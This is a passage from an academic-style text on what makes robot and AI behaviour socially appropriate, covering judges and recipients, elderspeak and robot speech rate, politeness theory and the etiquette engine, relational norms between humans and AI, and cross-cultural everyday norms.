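To test whether judgments of appropriateness depend on the recipient, researchers can change the recipient while keeping the pool of judges the same. In *Designing for Difference*, Livanec, Londoño and colleagues (2025) showed 112 people in the United States videos of a robot and a human unpacking a shopping basket together. The human was a young woman, a young man, a man on crutches or an older woman. The robot put the items for the fridge within the human's reach, and the human put them away. The viewers knew that the "robot" was a person in a bodysuit imitating a gripper arm.

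In the rudest version, the robot dealt with all the other groceries first and left its partner waiting. Viewers scored this 15 to 17 points below the other styles on a combined scale with a maximum of 66, and the robot's style explained about a fifth of the variance in the ratings (ω² = 0.196). In the other styles, from fastest to slowest, the robot unpacked all the fridge items at once, two for each non-fridge item, or one for each non-fridge item. The researchers had predicted that viewers would find the fastest pace unacceptable for the older woman and the man on crutches. But when the robot placed the items on the table, neither faster style scored significantly worse than the slowest for these two partners.

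The prediction about the man on crutches was doubtful from the start, because his disability did not affect how fast he could take a carton of milk. The task mainly required hands, and in the videos he kept up with the younger partners. The result for the older woman is less clear. Each video received only about 28 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the raters were observers who were not being hurried themselves.

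Temporary states such as anger also matter, at least in people's opinions. Participants in *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) wanted a robot to pass further away from them when they were angry, but were unsure whether it should come closer to a happy person. They also wanted it to keep further from children and old people, though some people in these groups may want the robot close enough to hear.

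### Three residents and three robots

Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, explains how to separate the contribution of the judge from that of whoever is judged. The method is the social relations model, which Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s to study how people see one another. It treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect

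The perceiver effect is how far a judge's average rating lies above or below the overall mean. The target effect is likewise how far the average rating a target receives lies from that mean. The relationship effect is what remains of a rating after the mean and these two effects are subtracted, and it represents the judge's particular response to that target. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for behaviours and situations, but uses judges and targets instead. Judges and targets need not belong to the same group. In Kenny's example fans rate singers, so residents can also rate robots.

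Suppose three residents of a retirement home rate how appropriately three robots behave, from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

| Resident | Reminder robot | Delivery robot | Cleaning robot | Resident's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Omar | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Lena | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot's mean | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The overall mean is 4. The reminder robot's mean is 5, so its target effect is +1. Its three ratings break down as follows:

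- Ruth: 4 = 4 + 1 + 1 − 2
- Omar: 5 = 4 + 0 + 1 + 0
- Lena: 6 = 4 − 1 + 1 + 2

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the reminder robot as the best of the three. But Ruth, the most generous judge, gives it her lowest score, while Lena, the strictest, likes it far better than the others. Perhaps it calls residents by their first names, which Ruth minds and Lena enjoys. Anyone who saw only the reminder robot's scores would think Ruth was the strict judge and might dismiss her complaint as grumbling. If the judges rated only one robot, nobody could tell whether a low score came from a judge's general strictness or her dislike of that robot.

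Researchers use the model to measure how much each component varies. In the table, the squared differences from the overall mean add up to 24, of which perceiver effects contribute 6, target effects 6 and relationship effects 12. Half the variation therefore comes from particular pairings of resident and robot, so no single improvement to a robot's manners would remove it. In real data, the proportions depend on the quality being judged. For physical attractiveness, Kenny puts the target's share at about 35%.

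A relationship effect calculated from a single rating also includes chance influences, such as Ruth having slept badly. Kenny notes that separating the relationship effect from chance takes several measurements, either on different occasions or with different questions. Kenny also reports that in three studies of first impressions between people, the average stability of relationship effects was only .27, while perceiver effects were much more stable. If the same is true of impressions of robots, a robot that changes its manner after Ruth's first frown may be responding to something that will be gone by the next day.

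The model also lacks a term for the recipient of the robot's action. It can describe Ruth's judgement of the reminder robot, but if she is watching the robot speak to Lena, her rating may also depend on Lena. A study of bystanders would have to vary the judge, the robot and the recipient separately.

Averages can hide disagreement between the people judging a robot. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), one robot answered a rude person rudely. One participant liked it least of all the robots, but two others ranked it second best, one of them because it stood up for itself.

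### What makes judges differ

Researchers have compared how people of different experience, age, gender and values judge robots, but they seldom asked directly whether a robot's conduct was appropriate. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people met a four-legged robot that looked either dominant or submissive. Their ratings of its safety depended on whether they had encountered the robot in person before (F = 4.8, p = 0.03), although its appearance had a clearer effect (F = 12.6, p < 0.001). *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), a comparison of Germany and Japan, suggests that experience changes acceptance only indirectly, through people's feelings about robots and the interactions they expect. This causal order was inferred from the data, so an experiment is needed to confirm it.

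*Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026) asked participants to choose between a highly reactive assistive robot and a less intrusive one. Age did not significantly predict the choice, and the results for experience were inconclusive. Gender did predict it (β = −2.47, p = 0.041): the odds of a man preferring the less intrusive robot were about a twelfth of a woman's. But the confidence interval for that ratio runs from less than a hundredth to about nine tenths, so the difference could be anywhere from slight to very large.

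Age may affect what people notice more than what they like. Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Mozos (2026), in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot*, point out that people become less sensitive to the direction of another's gaze as they age. An older user could miss a robot's glance at the pillbox and then find its spoken reminder abrupt. Less can be said about disabled people as judges, because Livanec and colleagues varied the disability of the person in the video, not of the viewer.

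Judgments also vary with people's values. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), about 200 people reacted to videos of someone abusing a robot. Their moral outlook had a moderate effect on their overall reactions (partial η² = .07), and more progressive viewers were more willing to interact physically with the robot (5.97 versus 5.46). In *When a feature becomes a bug*, people had to consider switching off a faulty robot that pleaded to keep its memories. Those inclined to see human qualities in machines were less willing to switch it off. Empathy predicted how uncomfortable people expected to feel, but not what they would decide, so questionnaires about discomfort and about the right course of action could identify different people as sensitive.

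Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy and inequality between groups. Bellon and colleagues report that people who score high on it generally rate the behaviour of homosexual people as more inappropriate than the same behaviour by heterosexual people. The actor's identity also affects judgements in the wider population. Live Science's *Americans Support Legal Rights, But Not PDA, for Gay Couples* describes a survey in which heterosexual respondents supported legal benefits equally for same-sex and heterosexual couples, but were much less supportive of public affection between same-sex partners. Averaging such ratings would build the prejudice into the standard, and a robot that learned from it would treat some couples worse than others.

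The effect of social dominance orientation on judgements of machines is less clear. PsyPost describes a study in which men were more interested than women in sexual relationships with robots, but this difference disappeared among people high in social dominance. That finding concerns attraction and is weak evidence about how people judge a machine's manners. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, which examines attitudes to ChatGPT, gives reasons to expect either a positive or a negative link with social dominance orientation.

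Even where traits matter, people with similar traits may want different things. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) gave ten people a 78-item questionnaire on traits including personality, empathy and trust in robots. The participants then looked at 1,800 scenes and chose which of five socially reasonable actions they would like a robot to take. Among the 45 possible pairs of participants, those with similar trust in robots or similar openness tended to make similar choices, while those with similar extraversion or conscientiousness tended to agree less. The extraversion result fits poorly with the paper's opening suggestion that extraverts may prefer more proactive help and introverts quieter support. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers had picked them from twenty volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed most. Participants' profiles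 did help language models predict individual choices, but the complete profile was not always the most useful.

### Slower speech for older users

When people adapt to each other's age, they most often go wrong in how they speak. "Elderspeak" is a simplified way of talking to older adults that resembles baby talk. Shaw, Gordon and Williams (2020), in *Understanding Elderspeak*, reviewed 83 articles and found that signs of old age or impairment prompt younger carers to use it. Findings conflict on whether it helps comprehension, partly because researchers define it differently.

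Older patients themselves nearly all prefer neutral speech to elderspeak. Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed 45 patients in a German hospital, aged 82 on average, two videos of the same nursing scenes. The nurse spoke neutrally in one video and used elderspeak in the other, with endearments, questions about whether "we" had taken our tablets, and loud, slow speech with exaggerated emphasis. Forty patients preferred neutral speech, four had no preference and one preferred elderspeak because it made them trust the nurse. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I feel treated disrespectfully" averaged 1.16 for neutral speech and 3.96 for elderspeak (r = 0.86). The researchers had planned to test whether gender, education or mood predicted the preference, but could not because only one patient preferred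 elderspeak.

This does not show that slow speech by itself is insulting, because the nurse combined it with other adjustments. The study also excluded patients with hearing problems or marked cognitive impairment, who might have benefited most from slower speech. García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, argues that shorter sentences, repetition and a slower pace can help people understand, but that listeners take these adjustments as a judgment of their competence when they are combined with exaggerated intonation. García recommends assessing each person's hearing, processing speed and vocabulary, and adjusting speech only where the results show a need. For example, a healthy older person with a large vocabulary but slower processing may need more time but does not need simpler words.

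Tuttösí, Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues (2026), in *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions*, encountered the problem with a robot in an American care community. In early trials, almost all residents said it spoke too fast. The team slowed its speech to 80% and tried it with 27 residents, whose average age was 83.5. Far fewer complaints were made about understanding it, but some residents still found it too fast, and others found its voice too high at times. To make the robot easier to hear, the team had used a mode meant for noisy places, which raises the pitch and slows the speech as the volume increases. The resulting slow, loud, high voice is uncomfortably close to that of Friedland's second nurse, although the residents did not describe it as patronising.

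In the team's earlier work with second-language speakers, slowing all of the speech improved comprehension somewhat, but it could also make listeners feel negatively about the voice and mishear particular words. Slowing only the difficult words and sounds helped comprehension and still sounded respectful.

A robot should not simply ignore age and speak at its normal speed until told otherwise, because that speed is also a guess about the listener, usually based on younger people with good hearing. Where nearly everyone in a home has said that the robot is too fast, a slower starting speed is considerate. The adjustment becomes stereotyping when the robot slows down for anyone with grey hair, stays slow after the person has shown that they don't need it, or adds endearments and sing-song intonation that don't help anyone hear.

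### Asking instead of classifying

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), one person who tried a healthcare robot called Emma suggested that it should ask whether people could hear it and whether it should speak louder. Another said it already spoke clearly and loudly enough for hearing aids. Asking would have worked for both, while a rule based on age would have failed one of them. Tuttösí and colleagues let people tell their robot to speak slower, faster, louder or softer, and also had it slow down only for difficult words. When it met at least 15 residents at a home for disabled adults, the team saw no problems with understanding it. The improvement can't be credited to the commands alone, because these residents differed from those in the first home and the team had changed several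 things at once.

A robot that asks people how they want to be spoken to still has to decide whom to ask. If it offers to speak more slowly only to people who look old, it has already classified them by age, and the offer may offend them as much as the slow speech would. It could instead ask everyone, or make the speed controls obvious and wait for people to use them.

The wording also matters. *Words and Language Matter*, a paper on language in the care of older people, warns against questions tacked on to a statement, such as "You don't want CPR? Do you?", which give only the illusion of a choice. "I'll speak slowly for you, all right?" has the same problem.

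Some people cannot say what they prefer, or cannot say it reliably. Some residents of the home for disabled adults did not speak, so they could not use voice commands. García notes that people with early dementia may find exaggerated intonation patronising, while people with severe dementia may need it to hold their attention. By then they may no longer be able to say which they prefer, and an answer from two years earlier may be out of date. Carers have to watch how the person responds. A machine that did the same would have to infer personal states, which raises privacy questions.

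Asking a user also reveals only what that user wants. In the American care community, many sessions were group activities for two to six people, and the robot's voice was often too quiet for some participants. If one resident asks the robot to speak up, the others have to listen to the louder voice too.

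## Relations between the agents

Two residents who are old friends can settle a disagreement about the robot's volume more easily than a new resident and the director of the home can. Bellon and colleagues place this difference under their fourth factor, relations.

Familiarity is the most obvious part of a relation. It allows a close friend, but not a plumber, to open the fridge without asking. Status and power are easy to confuse. The sociologist Theodore Kemper, whose theory Bellon and colleagues summarise, defines status by how far others take a person's wishes into account, and power by how far that person can direct what others do. A retired headteacher in a care home may have a good deal of status but hardly any power, while the night nurse who decides when the lights go out has power whatever the residents think of her. Roles also affect what is appropriate. A doctor can ask a patient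 to undress in the surgery, but not at a dinner party.

Relations between agents also affect how they move, in ways a sensor might detect. In an experiment that Bellon and colleagues cite, people made even simple gripping and pulling movements differently depending on how attractive they found their partner or which group they thought the partner belonged to.

Some of what people owe each other does not depend on their relationship. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes recognition respect, which everyone is entitled to, from appraisal respect, which people earn by their character or achievements. A head chef can speak more bluntly to a trainee than the trainee can to the chef, but has no right to humiliate anyone.

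### Face and the weight of a request

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the best-known account of how relations affect what people say. They started from Goffman's idea of "face", the public self-image that a person wants to preserve, and divided it into positive face, the desire to be valued and respected, and negative face, the desire to decide for oneself and act freely. Criticism threatens positive face and a request threatens negative face, so both are face-threatening acts. Miller, Ott and colleagues (2011), in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling*, point out that practically every interaction threatens face a little, because the hearer has to turn their attention to the speaker. A robot's reminder therefore threatens face a little too, however helpful it is.

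Speakers can soften either threat. "We need to work on this more" protects the hearer's positive face better than "You did this wrong". "Could you perhaps…" protects negative face, because it leaves the hearer room to refuse. Brown and Levinson proposed that the amount of softening depends on the weight of the act:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

S is the speaker and H the hearer. D is the social distance between them, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. D, P and R are each numbers from 1 up to some maximum. As W rises, a rational speaker chooses a more cautious strategy.

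Suppose Priya needs someone to read a ten-page report by tomorrow. In this invented example, the request's imposition is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, whoever she asks.

- Priya asks a friend: W = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5
- Priya asks her head of department: W = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10
- The head of department asks Priya: W = 3 + 1 + 3 = 7

The last two differ only in power (P). The distance between Priya and her boss is the same in both directions, but only one of them has power over the other.

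Large collections of real requests support the formula's term for power, P. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, found that Wikipedia editors became less polite after promotion, and that more powerful users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were also less polite. However, promotion may also change what editors have to ask for, and so alter R as well as P.

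### The etiquette engine

Christopher Miller, Peggy Wu and colleagues turned the formula into software, which they called an etiquette engine. It compares the weight of an act with the value of the politeness used, V:

imbalance = V − W

V can include gestures, posture and tone of voice as well as words. A particular observer, such as the hearer, estimates both V and W, so two observers may arrive at different results. The act should seem appropriate to the observer if V and W are roughly equal, rude if V falls short of W by more than a certain amount, and polite if V exceeds W by more than a certain amount.

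A designer needs another threshold to detect over-politeness as well. In the following table, again with invented values, an imbalance below −2 is rude, one from −2 to +2 is fitting, one above +2 and up to +5 is polite, and one above +5 is over-polite.

| Priya's wording | V | To her friend (W = 5) | To her head of department (W = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Read this by tomorrow, will you?" | 4 | −1, fitting | −6, rude |
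| "Could you possibly read this by tomorrow?" | 8 | +3, polite | −2, fitting |
| "I'm terribly sorry to trouble you, and do say no, but might you find time to read this by tomorrow?" | 12 | +7, over-polite | +2, fitting |

Bellon and colleagues illustrate the effect of R with two requests. "Could you please pass me the salt?" is polite enough, but "Please could you lend me your scarf?" may not be, because borrowing someone's clothes is a greater imposition.

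Miller and colleagues tested their model in several experiments, some on how polite people found a message and others on whether they complied with it. The results support the general idea that politeness has to match the weight of the act, but they give weaker support for the exact formula, because any formula that rises with distance, power and imposition would rank most messages in much the same order.

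It is doubtful that power and distance can simply be added, because one step of distance may not weigh as much as one step of power. *Should robots be polite?* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2023) cites studies in which the two affected politeness in different ways and interacted with other influences, such as mood and gender. If the effect of power depends on the hearer's mood, a plain sum will sometimes give the wrong answer.

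A single total also hides which factor makes a request difficult. On the same five-point scale, asking a stranger for the time might come to 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and asking a close friend for a large loan to 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. "Excuse me, sorry to bother you" suits the request to the stranger, but the friend would rather be told when the loan will be repaid.

The formula also treats the relation as fixed before anyone speaks, but wording can change it. If Priya sent her friend the long apologetic version, the friend might wonder what had gone wrong between them. People who want to become friends often start speaking a little less formally than they strictly should, and wait to see whether the other person does the same. An engine that always matched V to the current W could not do this.

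### Criticisms of Brown and Levinson

Brown and Levinson describe speakers who assess a risk and then choose a strategy. The linguist Sachiko Ide objected in 1989 that much politeness involves no such choice, because people discern what their place in society requires and speak accordingly. For example, a German speaker addresses an unfamiliar resident as *Sie* even when making a remark that hardly imposes on the resident, such as that it is raining.

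One reply is that both kinds of politeness exist. When Lumer and Buschmeier asked 17 German speakers about politeness between people, 14 described adapting to the individual listener, for example by being indirect or listening attentively. Seven described learned conventions, such as saying thank you or using the formal address. Lumer and Buschmeier conclude that the two views may complement each other. That seems right, but it means that Brown and Levinson's formula covers only part of politeness, though it was supposed to cover all of it.

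Helen Spencer-Oatey raised a different problem, that people also object to acts that don't threaten their face. She distinguishes threats to face from violations of people's social rights and from obstacles to their goals. A colleague who jumps the queue at the printer violates a right without harming anyone's self-image. A defender of Brown and Levinson could answer that queue-jumping threatens negative face because it restricts the others' freedom of action. This answer works, but it stretches negative face to cover any inconvenience. Spencer-Oatey also extends face to the groups and relationships a person identifies with, which explains why someone may laugh at a joke about themselves but take offence at the same joke about their sister.

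The etiquette engine partly answers Locher and Watts's criticism, because its middle band allows for unmarked behaviour. It deals less well with their claim that no expression is inherently polite. The engine needs a value for "Oi! Pen!", and the right value depends on who says it to whom. Since V is an observer's estimate, the engine can in principle use a different value for each pair of people, but someone would have to work out all those values.

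Brown and Levinson also held that every other influence, including status, ethnic identity and the situation, acts through distance, power and imposition. This makes it possible to explain most counterexamples within the formula. If a bad mood makes a request riskier, for example, one can say that it has temporarily increased the distance. But the formula predicts little if distance can be adjusted afterwards to fit any result.

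### Acts that politeness cannot repair

Some relations between people make an act inappropriate however politely it is done. A manager who propositions a trainee in very courteous language is still doing something seriously inappropriate, and more courtesy would only make it more unsettling. The engine, however, implies that a speaker can make any request appropriate by being polite enough.

In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans how far each of 20 relationships should serve the functions of care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. The sample was representative in age, race and gender. Care means helping according to need, reciprocity coordinates people of similar standing, hierarchy coordinates people of unequal authority, and mating covers sexual partnership. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average ratings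 for two of the relationships were as follows.

| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |

The researchers then chose 12 everyday actions that each weaken one of the functions, such as walking away from someone who is crying or refusing a reasonable order. A new group of 1,320 Americans rated how morally wrong the actions were, each person considering all 12 within one of ten relationships. The first group's expectations alone explained 30% of the variance in the second group's judgements, while ratings of how likely each action was in real life explained only 8%.

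When Earp and colleagues compared models of the average judgements, the one with relationship-specific expectations explained 69% of the variance. Models that used closeness, interdependence or genetic relatedness instead explained 44%, and none of these three was a significant predictor. This is a problem for a formula with a single term for distance, because closeness reduces the politeness that a request needs but also increases what people may expect of each other. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a cross-cultural study, summarises earlier findings that show both effects. It reports that people tolerate cruel remarks about their weight from their parents but not from colleagues, and that they may condemn someone for not helping a relative while accepting the same refusal between a seller and a customer.

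The model failed for reciprocity. Pairs of relationships with similar expectations about care tended to produce similar judgements of uncaring acts (r = .50). The same was true of mating (r = .69) and, less clearly, hierarchy (r = .29), but not of reciprocity (r = −.10). Earp and colleagues suspect that they had combined two kinds of reciprocity. Business partners keep track of who owes what, whereas friends respond to each other's needs and may be hurt by an exact repayment. The correlations are the corrected figures from *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024), which left the conclusions unchanged.

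Participants rated moral wrongness, which is narrower than social inappropriateness, so the results are only weak evidence of how people judge a guest who overstays or a colleague who tells too many jokes. The results also cover only Americans. In an older study that the paper cites, American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, and Egyptian wives thought the opposite.

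### Owner, patient, customer or companion

To apply any of this to a machine, a designer has to know the user's relation to it, and a user may have several relations to it at once. A man can own his care robot, be its patient when it brings his tablets, be a customer of the firm that updates it, and think of it as a companion in the evenings.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the appropriateness of a reply depends on the relationship between user and chatbot. A user tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser, but it would be badly out of place in an app that screens people for mental health problems.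 Even a maths tutor might put it more kindly, though, since a role can limit how much help someone should give without excusing coldness.

In their 2025 paper, Earp and colleagues replace reciprocity with a narrower function, transaction, in which people give in order to receive something comparable. They then ask how each function changes when one party is a machine, assuming that current AI systems feel nothing. Care can go only from the machine to the user, because the machine has no welfare for the user to look after. Transaction takes place mainly between the user and the company behind the machine. Earp and colleagues call this a layered relationship and compare it to a family with a nanny. The parents pay the nanny to look after the child, but they also love the child and will try to make the loss easier if they have to let the nanny go. A company has no comparable concern for its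 users unless it is profitable.

An update to the companion app Replika stopped its companions from responding to users' sexual advances. In the model's terms, the provider had changed a relationship of care and mating into one of care alone. Some users said the change harmed them.

Providers of companion apps therefore face a dilemma. If the app keeps reminding users that it is a paid service, they may feel let down by something they regard as a friend. If it doesn't, they may confide more than is wise. Whether the app's friendliness also deceives them is a separate question.

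How hierarchy applies to machines is less settled. Suppose an AI teacher tells a class to hand in its homework. If authority requires moral responsibility, which machines arguably lack, the order has no more force than a small child's orders to her older siblings. But if the machine teaches well, the pupils may come to feel that they ought to obey it. The P in the politeness formula would then rise even though no one had decided to give the machine authority.

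Testing these arguments and predictions requires comparing the same role when filled by a person and by a machine. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) propose asking, for example, how important it is for a human or an AI teacher to encourage a student, and then how the student should treat each.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) reports a study in which participants rated how socially appropriate it was to divide money in various ways, when either a person or a language model acting for a person made the division. When the recipient had no say, participants judged the machine's offers less appropriate than the same offers from a human. The difference was one of degree, since the most common rating was the same for both. Participants did not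 object to machines enforcing norms, so they may have fewer reservations about a machine that rejects a stingy offer than about one that makes it.

Users are often unsure what relation they are in. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) compared what knowledge workers said about AI with their chat logs. One worker who described it as a tool had written "Excellent work!" to it. If a designer asks users what a machine is to them, their behaviour may therefore contradict their answer. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people with AI companions describe them as more than tools but not human. Those in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity could apply to a partner that is not a person.

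### Whether people expect robots to be polite

Researchers have known since the 1990s that people are polite to computers, for instance when a computer asks them to evaluate it, but this does not mean that people expect politeness in return. In the summer of 2022, Lumer and Buschmeier interviewed the same 17 German speakers about this expectation. Most were students, and the group's average age was 29. Halfway through each interview, the researchers revealed a Furhat, a robot consisting of a talking head, and asked how it would behave at home, at work and in public.

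Most participants expected the robot to follow rules. Fourteen thought it would be informative and neutral, and eight expected its politeness to stay constant, since a robot is never hungry or annoyed. Thirteen mentioned that it has no feelings, and 16 that people or companies control what it does. One participant said that a robot could not really be polite, though its programmers might have paid attention to politeness. At home, however, nine participants expected to be able to adjust the robot's manner. One expected it to be extremely polite at first and gradually adopt the user's way of talking. Another wanted no special politeness from a robot bought to do a job.

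The interviews recorded expectations, which may change once people talk to the robot. Fifteen participants talked to it after their interviews, and five of the 11 who then gave a clear answer said their views had changed. The study also took place before ChatGPT made people familiar with fluent, adaptable machines.

Later experiments by Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), reported in *What a Thing to Say!*, found that people expect a robot to vary how politely it responds, which does not fit the idea of constant politeness. But participants judged direct, formal wording more appropriate and more effective than indirect, informal wording. Robots may therefore have to vary their politeness within a narrower range than people do.

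Customers can also react badly to friendliness. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) reports four experiments, each with about 410 participants, in which people imagined asking an AI representative for help, for example with an online order. They were less satisfied when the AI first chatted about the flu season than when it did not, apparently because they had not expected small talk and found it awkward. The experiments had no human representative, so some of the irritation may have come from having to wait for help rather than from the representative being an AI.

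*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) reports that language models relied too much on negative politeness, the cautious kind that avoids imposing, even on happy occasions. Negative politeness suits a stranger or a superior. But a user who shows a companion a new poem is hoping for positive politeness, and may take a hedged compliment to mean that the poem is bad.

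## Customary standards and their authority

How much of an imposition it is to ask for someone's scarf depends partly on what people in their culture expect of one another. Bellon and colleagues cover such expectations under customary standards, the last of their five factors. The standards they describe range from a volleyball team's tolerance of players arriving up to 15 minutes late for training to the protection of human dignity.

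The team could decide tomorrow that training starts on time, but it could not make humiliating a slow player acceptable by deciding that it is. Many customs between these extremes clearly exist, but their authority is uncertain.

### How a habit becomes a norm

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) describes social norms as patterns of behaviour that people follow because others expect them to. A common habit is not enough. Nearly everybody wears a coat in cold weather, but nobody takes offence at a person who goes without one. Someone who greets people by waving their hands wildly is only expressing a preference, but the wave may become a norm if others start to copy it and expect it in return. A newcomer who only nods will then seem cold. People pick up most norms without noticing, by spending time in a group and imitating its members.

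Bellon and colleagues use the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's definition of norms as "sanction-enforced behavioural regularities". A sanction can be slight, such as a raised eyebrow, or definite, such as the €5 a team fines a player for getting a yellow card by arguing with the referee. Rational choice theory assumes that people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of their actions, which would also explain why they sometimes break norms. For example, a man may drop his chewing gum on the floor because looking for a bin is more trouble than a few disapproving looks.

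The theory is less able to explain why a man carries his gum home along an empty street. Bellon and colleagues also describe the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's norm activation model, in which people who have internalised a norm feel guilty when they break it. Even an internalised norm affects what people do only if they notice a problem, feel responsible for it and can see a way to deal with it.

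### Four kinds of norm

Diekmann, building on work by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, classifies norms by the problems they solve. Shaking hands with the right hand is a coordination norm. The left would work just as well if everybody used it, but two people who offer different hands will fumble. Once most people use the right hand, nobody gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium.

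People need a cooperation norm when everyone benefits from an effort that each would rather leave to the others. Suppose five colleagues share an office kitchen. Washing up makes the kitchen tidier, which is worth 1 to each of the five, but the effort is a loss of 2 to whoever does it. With these invented numbers, each colleague faces the following choice.

| | The other four wash up | The other four don't |
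|---|---|---|
| Wash up | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Leave it | 4 | 0 |

Each colleague gains 1 by leaving the dishes, whatever the others do. But if all five leave them, each gets 0 instead of 3. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Disapproval that lowers an offender's payoff by more than 1 would solve it, but someone has to make the effort to disapprove, and each colleague would rather leave that to the others too.

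Distribution norms, such as the rule against pushing into a queue, settle who gets what, including who has to wait. Signal norms let people show that they are reliable partners. An expensive engagement gift can do this because a suitor who isn't serious would be reluctant to pay for it. Bellon and colleagues concede that this example, from American wedding culture, won't convince everybody, but they think many table manners and fashions may work similarly.

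Many customs solve more than one problem. A couple arriving at a hotel's revolving door will collide if both try to go first, and waste time if both wait. The custom that a man lets a woman go first prevents both problems. The opposite custom would too, as would one that favours the older person. So the fact that a custom prevents collisions doesn't show that it gives precedence to the right person.

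### Fixed rules or fresh negotiations

The philosopher John Searle explains social life through constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context K". Without the rules of chess, trapping a piece of carved wood would not count as checkmate. Bellon and colleagues apply this form to conduct, so that behaviour X counts as inappropriate in context K. If such rules were all that determined appropriateness, designers could in principle give a robot a table with a row for each behaviour and a column for each context.

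The philosopher Tom Poljanšek holds that cultural practices have no objective standards of this kind. People can renegotiate even a generally binding rule in any given situation, and standards look stable only because people have similar expectations. Greetings during the coronavirus pandemic fit this description well, since two people who met might hesitate between a handshake, an elbow bump and a nod, and decide on the spot.

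Some cases fit the view that customs are fixed rules, and others fit the view that people negotiate them. A guest who congratulates a widow at her husband's funeral has made a mistake before anyone reacts, and could probably not negotiate a different rule. But old friends who greet each other with insults have changed the rule between themselves, and no general table of customs would include their arrangement. How negotiable a custom is seems to depend on how many people would have to agree to change it. Two people can agree to stop shaking hands with each other, but to change the side of the road they drive on, they would need other drivers to agree too.

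Scholars disagree about whom manners serve. Goffman thought they make social life easier to join, since almost anyone can learn to return a greeting, and doing so commits nobody to any deep conviction. It also shows that a person has the situation enough under control to spare a moment for someone else. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought instead that manners mark and reproduce class differences, and that the upper class sets the standard by which others appear to have no manners at all. Elias's history gives this some support, since he describes refined conduct as spreading slowly down from the nobility.

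Goffman and Bourdieu may both be right, but about different manners. A newcomer can easily say good morning, but knowing which fork to use for the fish usually takes the right upbringing or a lot of anxious watching. A robot waiter that corrected a guest's choice of fork would be enforcing the kind of standard Bourdieu had in mind.

### Fifteen behaviours in ninety societies

If people constantly renegotiated their standards, one might expect those standards to differ widely around the world. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, including a funeral, a library and a party. Participants rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The main results come from the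 17,288 participants in 71 societies whose data the researchers had collected by their original deadline.

Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people worldwide consider inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate when walking down the street.

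People also agreed about why someone might object to a behaviour. They thought kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless. The researchers split the societies into two halves according to their moral values, and the answers from the two halves correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

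The behaviour itself explained 91% of the variation in whether people found something vulgar, but only 40% for inconsiderateness and 21% for lack of sense. A list of forbidden behaviours could therefore do much to keep a robot from being vulgar, but the robot also needs information about where it is to avoid being inconsiderate.

Societies differed more in how seriously they took these objections. The researchers measured each society's values with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. Societies scored higher if they put the welfare and freedom of individuals before loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden and explained 57% of the differences in how permissive societies were overall.

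Higher-scoring societies were generally more tolerant, especially of vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The differences were modest. Each additional point was associated with ratings about 0.28 higher on the six-point scale, so even the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 in ratings.

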